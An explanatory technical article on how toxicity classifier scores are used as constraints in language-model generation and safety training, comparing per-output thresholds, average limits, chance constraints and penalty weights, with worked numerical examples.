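# Safety constraints on generated text as classifier thresholds

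## Language models, toxicity classifiers and the two ways to use a score

Language models write text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. They learn to do this from large collections of web pages, and their output can reproduce the insults, slurs and threats in those pages, sometimes after a harmless prompt. To prevent this, developers often use a second program, a toxicity classifier, which reads a text and returns a number between 0 and 1 estimating the probability that the text is toxic.

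A developer can use the toxicity score to steer the language model in two ways. One is to push the score as low as possible. The other is to require only that the score stay below a stated limit, such as 0.1, and otherwise leave the model alone. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (Kumar, Malmi and colleagues, 2021) set out the threshold approach for text generation in a method called MuCoCO. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) extended it to MuCoLa, which produces many varied texts under the same kind of limit.

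### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Write x for the prompt and y = (y_1, …, y_N) for the continuation. At each position the model condenses everything written so far into a list of numbers, compares that list with a stored list for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the steps:

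P(y|x) = P(y_1|x) × P(y_2|x, y_1) × … × P(y_N|x, y_1, …, y_(N−1))

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻²⁰, so researchers work with the logarithm, log P(y|x), which turns the product into a sum.

To sample from the model, a program draws the first token at random in proportion to its probability, appends it to the prompt, runs the model again to get new probabilities and draws the next token. Two runs on the same prompt will usually give different texts. Over very many runs, each text appears with a frequency close to P(y|x), which is what it means to follow the model's own distribution. Most systems trim the list of possible tokens before each draw. Nucleus sampling, a common variant, keeps only the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach some total, such as 0.9, and draws from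 those. A program can instead search for the single most probable text. MuCoCO searches and MuCoLa samples, but both use the same thresholds.

Controlled generation means producing text with some property that the language model's training did not aim at. The property might be politeness in a dialogue system, formality in a translation, the presence of a required keyword, or the absence of toxicity. Some methods retrain the model on suitable text. Others leave the model unchanged and adjust its next-token probabilities as it generates. Toxicity is difficult for these methods because it is a property of the whole text, and half a sentence may give little sign of how it will end. MuCoCO and MuCoLa therefore revise the entire text at once.

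### Where the score comes from

The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has offered as a free online service since 2017. Jigsaw also published much of the data that other researchers use to train their own classifiers. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how one large collection was labeled. Paid raters read 1.8 million comments from online forums and marked each as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. About 8% of the comments were labeled toxic.

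*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that each comment's label is the fraction of raters who marked it toxic, and that ten raters saw each comment, with more than a hundred for some. However, the sample record in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists only four raters. The public competition built on this data converted the fraction to a binary label using a threshold of 0.5, so a comment that half the raters marked toxic has the same label as one that all of them did.

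For MuCoLa, Kumar and colleagues took the competition's comments, about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic, and discarded most of the non-toxic ones to make the two classes equal in size. They then used this balanced set to train RoBERTa-base, a mid-sized language model designed to analyze text rather than generate it.

A classifier of this type first computes an unbounded number z for the text, then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

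p_toxic(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives 0.5, a z of about −2.2 gives 0.1, and a z of about −4.6 gives 0.01. Training adjusts the network to lower a penalty for each comment, equal to −log p_toxic if the comment is labeled toxic and −log(1 − p_toxic) if it is not. For an output of 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 if the comment is labeled toxic and 0.11 if it is not. With unlimited data, the average penalty is lowest when the output equals the true probability of the toxic label given the text, which is why the output is read as a probability. Below, "toxicity score" means p_toxic(y).

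Real classifiers may fall short of that ideal, and calibration describes how close they come. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that one in ten of all texts scored 0.1 is toxic. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to correctness, so that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. They found that the large networks of the time were overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families were both accurate and well calibrated, so knowing that a classifier is a neural network is not enough to tell whether it is well calibrated, and someone has to check.

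Calibration also depends on the mix of texts being scored. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a set where half the texts are toxic. In that set, a score of 0.1 means the odds that a text is toxic are one to nine. In the original pool of comments, only 8% are toxic. If toxic and harmless comments each look the same as before, the odds are multiplied by 8/92, and only about 1% of the comments scored 0.1 are toxic.

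Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's toxicity score can be read as a probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, wrote that it can, because Jigsaw had calibrated it with isotonic regression, a procedure that fits a rising step function from raw scores to observed frequencies. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, wrote that the score is not calibrated to any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised it against a set that was half toxic and half not. Both descriptions can be true, since a score fitted to a half-toxic set may be right for that set and wrong for the text that a language model writes. Perspective's own documentation, as quoted in a GitHub thread, gives another interpretation, in which 0.8 means that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. This interpretation concerns how many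 people would call one text toxic, whereas calibration usually concerns the share of toxic texts among many.

### Minimising the score, or keeping it under a threshold

An objective is a quantity that a method tries to minimize or maximize. A constraint is a requirement that the result must meet, with no credit for exceeding it. The toxicity score can be used as either.

As an objective on its own, the instruction is

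minimise p_toxic(y) over all texts y

Taken literally, this would be satisfied by one bland sentence repeated in answer to every prompt, so practical methods combine it with the language model's own preference:

minimise −log P(y|x) + λ · p_toxic(y)

Here λ is a penalty weight, a fixed number that sets how much a unit of toxicity counts against the main objective. If a method samples instead of searching, the same formula describes a new distribution in which each text's probability is proportional to P(y|x) · e^(−λ · p_toxic(y)). The penalty lowers the weight of every text with a score above zero, and lowers it more for higher scores.

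As a constraint, the score enters differently:

draw y from P(y|x), subject to p_toxic(y) ≤ ε

The threshold ε is the highest score allowed. Texts that score above it have probability zero, and the rest keep the proportions that the language model gave them, rescaled to sum to one. One can sample from this distribution exactly, though slowly, by drawing texts from the model until one scores at or below ε. MuCoCO keeps the same limit but looks for the single allowed text with the lowest −log P(y|x).

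To illustrate the difference, suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations, A, B and C, with λ = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| Continuation | Toxicity score | Probability under the model | Under pure minimisation | With penalty weight 10 | With threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

The model makes B two and a half times as probable as A. The threshold preserves that ratio because both texts pass. The penalty cuts it to about 1.4 because B scores slightly higher, and it leaves C a small chance of appearing. Minimising the score alone always returns A. Whether the threshold should ignore the difference between 0.02 and 0.08 depends on how well the classifier distinguishes texts at that end of its scale.

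The figure of 0.1 comes from the MuCoLa paper, where Kumar and colleagues use it as an example of requiring the score to be below a threshold instead of only trying to reduce it. Their main toxicity experiment used a much stricter threshold of 0.01. In a side comparison on 100 prompts, they tested 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01. They describe the thresholds as tunable hyperparameters, or settings that the user picks, so 0.1 has no special status as a safety level.

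### How researchers measure the output

A method that lowers toxicity can damage the text in other ways, and experiments therefore report several measures together.

Perplexity is the usual stand-in for fluency. A language model reads the finished text and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) · log P(y|x) )

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/30, the perplexity would be 30, the same as if there were 30 equally likely options at each step. The MuCoLa experiments used GPT2-XL, a larger relative of the model that generated the text, to compute perplexity. Repetitive text made of common words can have a very low perplexity, so Kumar and colleagues judge a method by how close its perplexity comes to that of unconstrained output.

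Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 measure repetition across a set of samples. Each divides the number of distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, by the length of the text, where n is 1, 2 or 3. A sentence in which no word recurs has a Dist-1 of 1, and 25 copies of it taken together have a Dist-1 of 0.04.

Most work on toxicity thresholds during generation uses two measures from RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each of four toxicity bands, and cut each sentence in half to make a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores each one.

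Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maxima over the prompts. With P for the set of prompts and s(p, i) for the score of the i-th continuation of prompt p,

expected maximum toxicity = (1/|P|) · Σ_p max_i s(p, i)

Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. Some papers write "above 0.5", which makes no practical difference. The name can mislead, because this is a frequency over prompts and not a classifier's score for any one text. MuCoLa applies its threshold to the score from its internal RoBERTa classifier, while the reported toxicity comes from Perspective, so a text can pass one classifier and fail the other.

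Both measures depend on the worst of several attempts, so they rise with the number of attempts. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of reaching 0.5, a prompt would have a 40% chance of producing at least one such text in 25 attempts, but only a 10% chance in five. This affects comparisons because later benchmarks changed the number of attempts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses ten continuations of up to 512 tokens, and the responses collected on Stanford AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* page come from runs with five. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* adds average toxicity, the mean of all the scores, which does not rise just because there are more attempts but can hide a rare, very toxic output among many mild ones.

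Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, so new measurements of this kind will soon need another scorer.

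## What "below 0.1" can mean

The statement that a model's toxicity stays below 0.1 could mean that the limit applies to the score of each text, the mean of many scores, or the rate at which the model produces texts that break some rule. A model can meet one of these requirements while failing another.

In the formulas below, y is an output drawn at random from the model. E[…] is the mean over many such draws, and Pr[…] is the share of draws in which the bracketed event occurs. If a requirement covers many prompts, the prompt is also drawn at random, from a collection the developer must specify.

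### Five requirements

A per-output threshold applies to each text separately:

p_toxic(y) ≤ ε for every output y

Kumar and colleagues use this form in MuCoLa. A program can check it on a single text without knowing the model's other outputs. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies the same form to a whole model, which it calls "critically safe" if every response the model can give to every prompt in a dataset has a cost of zero or less. The cost comes from a cost model trained on human judgments of harm, and it can be any number, positive or negative.

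An average threshold applies to the mean over many outputs:

E[p_toxic(y)] ≤ d

A limit of 0.1 on the average score still allows individual texts to score higher. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists limits on the average among the most popular ways to write a safety requirement in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward. Safe RLHF, a method for training chat models, also uses this kind of limit.

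A chance constraint limits how often the model may break a rule. If the rule is that a text must score no higher than ε, the constraint is

Pr[p_toxic(y) > ε] ≤ δ

This kind of constraint requires choosing a threshold ε and a rate δ. An output that scores above ε is a violation, and at most a fraction δ of outputs may be violations. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, up to one output in twenty may score above 0.1, by any amount.

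The idea comes from planning the supply of heating oil. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented it as a tool for planning under uncertainty, and *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) later described how it arose. Charnes, Cooper and their colleague Symonds were building a model for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to make, store and distribute heating oil without knowing how cold the winter would be. They first treated the weather as an opponent in a game and planned for the worst possible weather. That seemed the wrong way to model weather, and the requirement was too strict for the company, which wanted to supply all demand but had already failed to do so in some cold spells. The three therefore looked for a way to state a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

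The same reasoning applies to a language model that answers ordinary users, whose prompts vary somewhat like the weather. It applies less well when users search for prompts that break the model, because the rate δ is defined over a fixed distribution of prompts and these users deliberately pick prompts that are rare in it.

Even with ordinary users, the choice of pool matters. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, sets the limit separately for each input and criticizes methods that control only the average over inputs. Suppose one prompt in ten leads to a violation half the time and the other nine never do. The overall rate is 5%, which meets δ = 0.05, but the rate for anyone who types one of the bad prompts is 50%.

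A limit on single answers also differs from a limit on conversations, because the chance of at least one violation rises with the number of answers. A developer can limit conversations directly by using the fact, described by Wachi and colleagues, that the probability of at least one violation is no larger than the expected number of violations. A rate of 0.2% per answer therefore keeps the chance of any violation in a 25-answer conversation at or below 5%, even if violations tend to occur together.

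All of these formulas refer to the model's true behavior, which nobody can observe directly. A developer sees a finite sample of outputs, and a lucky sample can make a bad model look good. A requirement with statistical confidence takes this into account. Write r for the true violation rate and U for an upper bound on r that the developer computes from the sample. The method for computing U must satisfy

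Pr over samples[r ≤ U] ≥ 1 − α

and the developer accepts the model only if U ≤ δ. With α = 0.05, this procedure approves a model whose true rate exceeds δ at most 5% of the time. The two small numbers have different jobs. The rate δ is a tolerance for bad outputs, and α is a tolerance for misleading samples. A developer can attach the same kind of confidence to an average threshold by computing an upper bound on the mean score.

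The strictest requirement is that violations have no chance of occurring:

Pr[p_toxic(y) ≤ ε] = 1

A model's output scores below 0.1 "almost surely" if it does so with probability 1. Requiring this is a chance constraint with δ = 0. For texts of limited length, it means that every text the model could write must meet the per-output threshold. If a hundred texts all score below 0.1, each meets that threshold, but they don't prove that the constraint holds, because the next text may score 0.1 or higher.

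An ordinary language model cannot meet this requirement by itself because it gives every token a probability above zero. Unless a program removes some tokens before each draw, any text can appear, however rarely. A filter that discards every text scoring above ε meets the requirement, but it guarantees only a low score, and a low-scoring text can still be toxic. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves an almost-sure guarantee for an idealized version of its method, InferenceGuard, and reports measured safety rates of 91.04% and 100% on two models.

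A small problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows that many runs can exceed a limit that the average meets. An agent can go left, which earns one point and causes one unit of damage, or go right, after which it earns no more points and causes no more damage. If damage may never exceed five units, the best plan is to go left exactly five times. If only the average damage has to stay at five, the paper's best plan is to go left with probability 5/6 at every step. Both plans earn five points and cause five units of damage on average. Under the random plan, damage exceeds five units whenever the agent goes left six times in a row, which happens in (5/6)⁶, or about a third, of runs.

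### Two models that both average below 0.1

"Probability" has two meanings in these requirements. The toxicity score is the probability that a particular text is toxic, given its words. The violation rate is the probability that a new text written by the model will break the rule. A score of 0.09 on one text gives no information about the model's violation rate, nor does that rate determine the score of any text.

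Suppose model A gives 100 outputs that all score 0.09, and model B gives 92 that score 0.001 and 8 that score 0.95. Assume for now that these proportions hold in the long run.

| Requirement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Every output scores at most 0.1 | Yes | No, 8 score 0.95 |
| The average score is at most 0.1 | Yes, 0.09 | Yes, 0.077 |
| At most 5% of outputs score above 0.1 | Yes, 0% | No, 8% |
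| With probability one, no output scores above 0.1 | Yes | No |
| At most 5% of outputs are toxic, if scores are calibrated | No, 9% | No, 7.7% |

The rows about individual scores show that Model A meets the per-output threshold and Model B does not. But if the scores are calibrated for the texts that these models write, Model B produces fewer toxic texts, about 92 × 0.001 + 8 × 0.95 = 7.7 compared with about 100 × 0.09 = 9 for Model A.

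The reason is that for calibrated scores

Pr[y is toxic] = E[p_toxic(y)]

If the score is calibrated, its average is the expected share of toxic texts, so a threshold d on the average score is a chance constraint on toxicity itself, with d as the permitted rate. Both models meet a limit of 10% toxic texts and fail a limit of 5%. The chance constraint in the third row of the table gives a different answer because it applies to the score rather than to toxicity itself.

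A per-output threshold of 0.1 thus limits how likely any one text is to be toxic, but allows up to one toxic text in ten. Over 10,000 answers, Model A would produce about 900 toxic ones. Mohandas gives a similar example, in which a model is wrong 10% of the time and every answer receives the same confidence score. No cutoff can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so a system must accept all of them or none. If it accepts them all, 10% are wrong, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

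The chance constraint on scores depends heavily on the value of ε. If a developer lowers ε from 0.1 to 0.05, Model A's violation rate rises from 0% to 100% while Model B's stays at 8%, even though neither model has changed. When scores cluster near the threshold, the violation rate mostly reflects the developer's choice of ε.

If the scores are calibrated, the average gives the right count of toxic texts, but it can't be used to tell whether anyone can find them. In Model B, nearly all of the expected toxic texts are among the eight that score 0.95. A filter at 0.1 would remove those eight and leave 92 texts, of which about 0.1% are toxic. The same filter would remove nothing from Model A, and 9% of its texts would still be toxic. With the filter, Model B is much safer than Model A, but 8% of its outputs are discarded.

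These conclusions depend on calibration at both ends of the scale. Suppose the classifier is calibrated on a half-toxic set, as in the earlier example, and that its scores mean the same thing for the models' texts as for the original pool of forum comments, where 8% are toxic. A score of 0.09 then corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%, and a score of 0.95 to about 62%. Model A would produce about one toxic text in 100 and Model B about five. The per-output threshold would then favor the safer model after all, and nobody could tell from the scores alone which case applied.

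Sample size also matters. If the only evidence is 100 outputs, Model A's record of no scores above 0.1 supports a violation rate of at most 3% with 95% confidence, because a model with a higher rate would produce no violations in 100 outputs less than 5% of the time. This is enough to show that Model A meets the 5% chance constraint. Model B's eight violations do not firmly establish that it breaks the limit, because a model with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce eight or more in about 13% of such samples. The developer still should not approve Model B on this evidence.

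Supporting a smaller limit takes a much larger sample. For a limit of 5% with 95% confidence, 59 outputs without a violation are enough. A limit of 0.1% takes almost 3,000. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) note more generally, in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, that random sampling may be the only way to check a chance constraint, and that it takes too many samples to be practical when the permitted rate is small.

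### Safety compensation

Peng and colleagues object to average thresholds because very safe outputs can offset unsafe ones, an effect they call "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, and any cost above zero counts as unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets an average threshold of zero even though half of its answers are unsafe.

Model B shows the same effect. With a limit of 0.1, each of the 92 low-scoring outputs is 0.099 below the limit, for a total of about 9.1. The other eight are each 0.85 above it, for a total of 6.8. Because the first total is larger, the average score is below the limit and passes.

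If the scores are calibrated, their average is the expected share of toxic texts, and Model B's share is smaller than Model A's. The 92 low scores are evidence that almost all of those texts are harmless, so it is reasonable for them to lower the average. A developer might still reject Model B because its eight worst texts are almost certainly toxic and a filter could have caught them. That is a good reason to add a per-output threshold, but it does not show that the average is wrong.

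The objection is stronger for costs that are not probabilities. A toxicity score cannot fall below zero, so with d = 0.1 a text that scores 0 is only 0.1 below the limit, while a text that scores 1 is 0.9 above it. Nine texts that score 0 are needed to offset one that scores 1, so texts that score 1 can make up at most 10% of the output. Costs that are not probabilities have no such lower bound, so one answer with a cost of −100 could offset nineteen answers with a cost of 5.

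Peng and colleagues train the cost model with a formula that converts a cost into the probability of an unsafe label, using the same sigmoid function as a toxicity classifier. A cost of zero therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a cost of −10 to about 0.00005, and a cost of 5 to about 0.993. In their two-answer example, the average probability is about 0.5, which would fail an average threshold of 0.1. The safe answer offsets the unsafe one mostly because the average is taken over costs. Moving an answer from −5 to −10 lowers the average cost as much as moving one from 5 to 0, although the first change hardly affects the risk and the second halves it.

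Their experiments suggest this happens in practice. They trained Llama3.2-3B, a small chat model, with Safe RLHF and measured an average cost of −6.92, well below the limit of zero. Only 76.74% of its responses were individually below the limit, so nearly a quarter counted as unsafe. In another experiment, they started with a model whose average cost was below zero even though almost half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average threshold did not make it safer, because the model already satisfied the constraint and training could focus on improving helpfulness.

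Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization, averages only the amount by which each response exceeds the limit, so a safe response counts as zero however safe it is. It raised Llama3.2-3B's share of safe responses to 91.46%. The same cost model guided the training and graded these results, which may overstate the method's benefit. However, GPT-4, judging responses to a largely different set of prompts, also rated more of them safe after the new method (68.60%) than after Safe RLHF (45.91%).

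With a limit of 0.1, the average excess is 0 for Model A and 0.068 for Model B. Low scores can no longer offset high ones, but the average also no longer reflects that Model A's texts, at 0.09 each, may add up to more toxicity than Model B's. Averaging only the excess makes sense if scores below the limit are too unreliable to compare, or if a small chance of harm spread over many texts is more acceptable than a few texts that are almost certainly harmful.

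### Why researchers still use averages

The main argument for an average threshold is that the alternatives are hard to train for. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) starts with a limit on the cost of every response, then replaces it with a limit on the average, because a neural network would otherwise have to keep every possible response below the limit. Peng and colleagues concede the difficulty, calling the search for a model that is safe on every response "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)".

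An average fits easily into existing training methods. Training for helpfulness already tries to raise an average, the expected reward. With a penalty weight λ on the cost,

E[reward − λ · cost] = E[reward] − λ · E[cost]

so a developer can subtract the weighted cost from each response's reward and use an ordinary algorithm. Wachi and colleagues give this match between the constraint and the objective as a reason for the popularity of average constraints.

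Averages also change smoothly. If training shifts all of Model A's scores from 0.09 to 0.11, the average rises by only 0.02, but the share of outputs above 0.1 goes from 0% to 100%. A training method that works by small improvements gets little guidance from a quantity that stays flat and then jumps. Nemirovski and Shapiro describe a related problem, that the settings satisfying a chance constraint may form a non-convex set. Settings halfway between two acceptable ones can then be unacceptable, and a gradual search can get stuck.

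This argument is weaker against chance constraints than against a limit on every output. A violation rate is itself the average of a quantity that equals 1 when an output breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to train robots under both kinds of constraint with one method. They estimate from sampled runs how a change in the robot's controller would affect the violation rate, which does not require differentiating the jump from 0 to 1. Rare violations are still a problem, because at a rate of 0.1%, about nine out of ten batches of 100 samples contain no violations and provide no training signal.

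Conditional value at risk, which Nemirovski and Shapiro discuss, is a compromise between the two. It is roughly the average over the worst share δ of cases. For δ = 5%, it is 0.09 for Model A and 0.95 for Model B. If this average is at or below ε, the chance constraint also holds. In many problems the average is easier to optimize because it does not jump. Unlike a chance constraint, it also accounts for how far the worst outputs exceed the limit.

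A limit on the average score can also guarantee a chance constraint if it is strict enough. Because toxicity scores are never negative, the share of outputs above ε is at most the average score divided by ε. To ensure that no more than 5% of outputs score above 0.1, the average must be at most 0.005, one twentieth of the limit that both models meet. Model A, with an average of 0.09, would miss this threshold even though none of its outputs scores above 0.1. The inequality does not hold for costs that can be negative. For those, no threshold on the average limits the share of unsafe responses unless costs also have a lower bound.

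## Why set a threshold rather than minimise the score

A penalty weight can often enforce an average threshold, so a developer might instead put a weight on the toxicity score and increase the weight until the output looks clean enough. In the papers on MuCoCO and MuCoLa, Kumar and colleagues give three arguments for setting a threshold. First, the right weight is hard to find when the quantities involved have different scales. Second, some of the texts a developer would most like to have can't be reached with any weight. Third, a penalty changes how often the model writes texts that were already acceptable. The strength of each argument depends largely on whether the threshold applies to every output or to the average.

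### Weights and scales

A penalty weight sets the trade-off between a text's probability and its toxicity score. In the formula −log P(y|x) + λ · p_toxic(y), a weight of λ = 10 means that a text whose toxicity score is 0.1 higher must be about 2.7 times as probable to get the same total. Few developers have an opinion about what that trade-off should be, but they are more likely to have one about how toxic a text may be.

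The weight on the classifier score that produces an acceptable text differs between prompts. Suppose the most probable continuation scores 0.5 and the best clean one scores 0. If the clean one's −log P is 2 units higher, a search will prefer it only if the weight is above 4. If the difference is 6 units, the weight must be above 12. A developer has to find a suitable weight by trial and error, but can set a threshold directly at the highest acceptable score.

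Good weights are harder to find when there are more requirements. MuCoCO's experiments impose up to six at once, on properties such as formality and similarity to a source text. Trying only five values for each of six weights would take 15,625 runs. The terms in the sum can also differ in scale. Kumar and colleagues point out that a classifier's negative log-probability can be any positive number, while a sentence similarity usually lies between 0 and 1, so the similarity may have hardly any influence on the sum.

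A threshold can also be converted to any scale that keeps the scores in order without changing which texts pass. Requiring p_toxic ≤ 0.1 is the same as requiring log p_toxic ≤ log 0.1, and Kumar and colleagues use the logarithmic version in MuCoLa because it gives the method better gradients. A penalty's effect depends on the scale, so a developer who switches scales and keeps the same weight changes the objective. On the original scale, lowering a score from 0.30 to 0.08 reduces the penalty about four and a half times as much as lowering one from 0.05 to 0.001, but on the logarithmic scale it reduces it only about a third as much.

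Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general and test it on a small classification task. The classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They first tried 20 fixed penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then gave the training program the 70% limit and let it adjust the weight (called a Lagrange multiplier), raising it while the average was too low and lowering it afterward. They tried the same 20 values as step sizes, which set how fast the weight changes, and 15 of them reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty weight that came closest.

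Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a working weight between 1 and 2.15, so the experiment shows only that the usable range was narrow. They argue that training with a badly chosen step size still solves the right problem, though poorly, while a badly chosen weight changes the problem being solved. The extra computation was about 5% per run in this task and under 2% in another, much less than repeating the training with a new weight would require.

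A weight that works in one setting may also fail in the next. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compared penalties and limits in simulated buildings, where a controller had to keep rooms within a comfortable temperature range and spend little on energy and carbon emissions. On 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight did 0.2% better than a strict limit on the predicted temperature. On 48 new buildings, the same weight did 3.9% worse. It was 11.6% worse in Phoenix and no different in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore. Prompts may well differ as much as buildings do, but we can't infer the size of the effect for toxicity from these simulations.

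In practice, a threshold is easier to judge than a weight, because a developer can read a few texts that score 0.1 and decide whether they are acceptable, while no individual text corresponds to a weight of 10. Someone still has to choose the threshold, though, and 0.1 has a clear meaning only if the classifier's scores do.

### Texts that no weight selects

Even a developer with unlimited time for tuning can miss good texts. The table compares three candidate continuations of a prompt. The loss is −log P(y|x), so a lower loss means a more probable text. The last three columns give the loss plus the weighted toxicity score, which a penalty method tries to minimise.

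| Text | Loss | Toxicity score | Total, weight 2 | Total, weight 4 | Total, weight 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Y | 2.8 | 0.09 | 2.98 | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Z | 3.0 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A threshold of 0.1 rules out X and selects Y, which has a lower loss than Z. A penalty would select Y only if its weight were above 1.8/0.41 (about 4.39), so that Y beats X, and below 0.2/0.09 (about 2.22), so that Y beats Z. No weight meets both conditions. Any weight below 4 selects X, and any above 4 selects Z.

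Yet Y is a reasonable choice. All three texts are on the Pareto front, the set of outputs for which no other output is better on one measure without being worse on another. On a plot of toxicity against loss, Y lies slightly above the straight line from X to Z, which makes the front non-convex. Minimizing a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line up from below until it touches a point, and the weight sets the line's slope. Whatever the slope, the line touches X or Z before it reaches Y.

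Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova, in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), explain how gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, behaves on such a front. They compare the process to a pebble rolling down a tilted plane, where changing the weight changes the tilt. If the front curves one way, the pebble settles between the ends, and a small change of tilt moves it a little. If the front curves the other way, the pebble always rolls to one end, where one of the two goals is ignored. Their example changes only the model and keeps the losses and training method the same. They add that practitioners can almost never see the shape of the front, so they may keep tuning a weight that cannot give them what they want.

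Kumar and colleagues state that the front is non-convex in their setting because neural networks compute all the objectives. That makes non-convexity likely but does not prove it. A simpler reason is that texts are separate items. There is no sentence halfway between X and Z, so unless every text on the front happens to lie on the lower edge of the plot, no fixed weights will find some of them. As evidence, Kumar and colleagues plot the losses for one machine translation with a requirement on similarity to the source. With fixed weights, one of the two losses always failed to fall, but with their own method both fell smoothly. This shows that the problem can occur, but one translation is too few to tell how often.

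Missing Y may also not matter much. A developer who uses a weight above 4 gets Z, which has a toxicity score of zero and is only about 18% less probable than Y. Real prompts have a huge number of possible continuations, and the gaps between the ones that a weight can select may be small. A different penalty formula can also make a lost text selectable. For example, if the penalty uses the square of the toxicity score, Y wins at any weight between about 7.5 and 24.6. However, the developer would have to know which formula to use.

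### Why an ordinary Lagrangian also misses Y

Writing down a threshold does not guarantee that a method will find the text it calls for. A standard approach, known as solving the dual, turns the limit back into a weight. For each weight λ, it finds the smallest value of

loss + λ · (toxicity score − 0.1)

and then it chooses the λ that makes this smallest value as large as possible. In the example, the smallest value is 1 + 0.4λ, from X, for weights up to 4, and 3 − 0.1λ, from Z, for weights above 4. The peak is 2.6 at λ = 4, where X and Z tie. At that weight Y comes to 2.76, so the method passes over it again.

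In their follow-up essay, Degrave and Korshunova show the same failure with gradient descent. On a front of the awkward shape, some of their solutions ignored the limit altogether. When they adjusted the multiplier during the search instead of fixing it beforehand, their example swung back and forth without settling. Adding damping, which reduces these swings, made it settle, and MuCoCO uses this damped version. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* relates a similar correction to an older technique, which adds a curved penalty to the straight one. As with the squared score above, the curvature makes points like Y reachable.

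Ramirez and colleagues give a one-variable problem in which no fixed weight recovers the right answer. In their tests, a damped multiplier recovered it at limits between 0.1 and 0.8, but the undamped version did not converge. Whether the second argument holds in practice therefore depends on how a program enforces the threshold.

A fixed weight can also reach Y if the penalty starts at the threshold. Suppose the method charges only for the amount by which a score exceeds 0.1:

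loss + w · max(0, toxicity score − 0.1)

X's total is now 1 + 0.4w, while Y and Z have no penalty, so their totals are just their losses of 2.8 and 3.0. Y has the lowest total for every w above 4.5. There is no upper limit on w, because raising it no longer favours Z over Y.

An old result in optimization, noted in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026), is that a penalty proportional to the excess over the threshold can match the constrained solution at a large but finite weight, whereas a penalty on the squared excess generally does so only as the weight grows to infinity. This is because the squared penalty is almost flat near the threshold, so a tiny violation adds almost no penalty. *CSPO* (2026), which concerns safe reinforcement learning, adds that the finite-weight result holds only under further mathematical conditions, and that large weights can make training noisy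 and the trained system too cautious.

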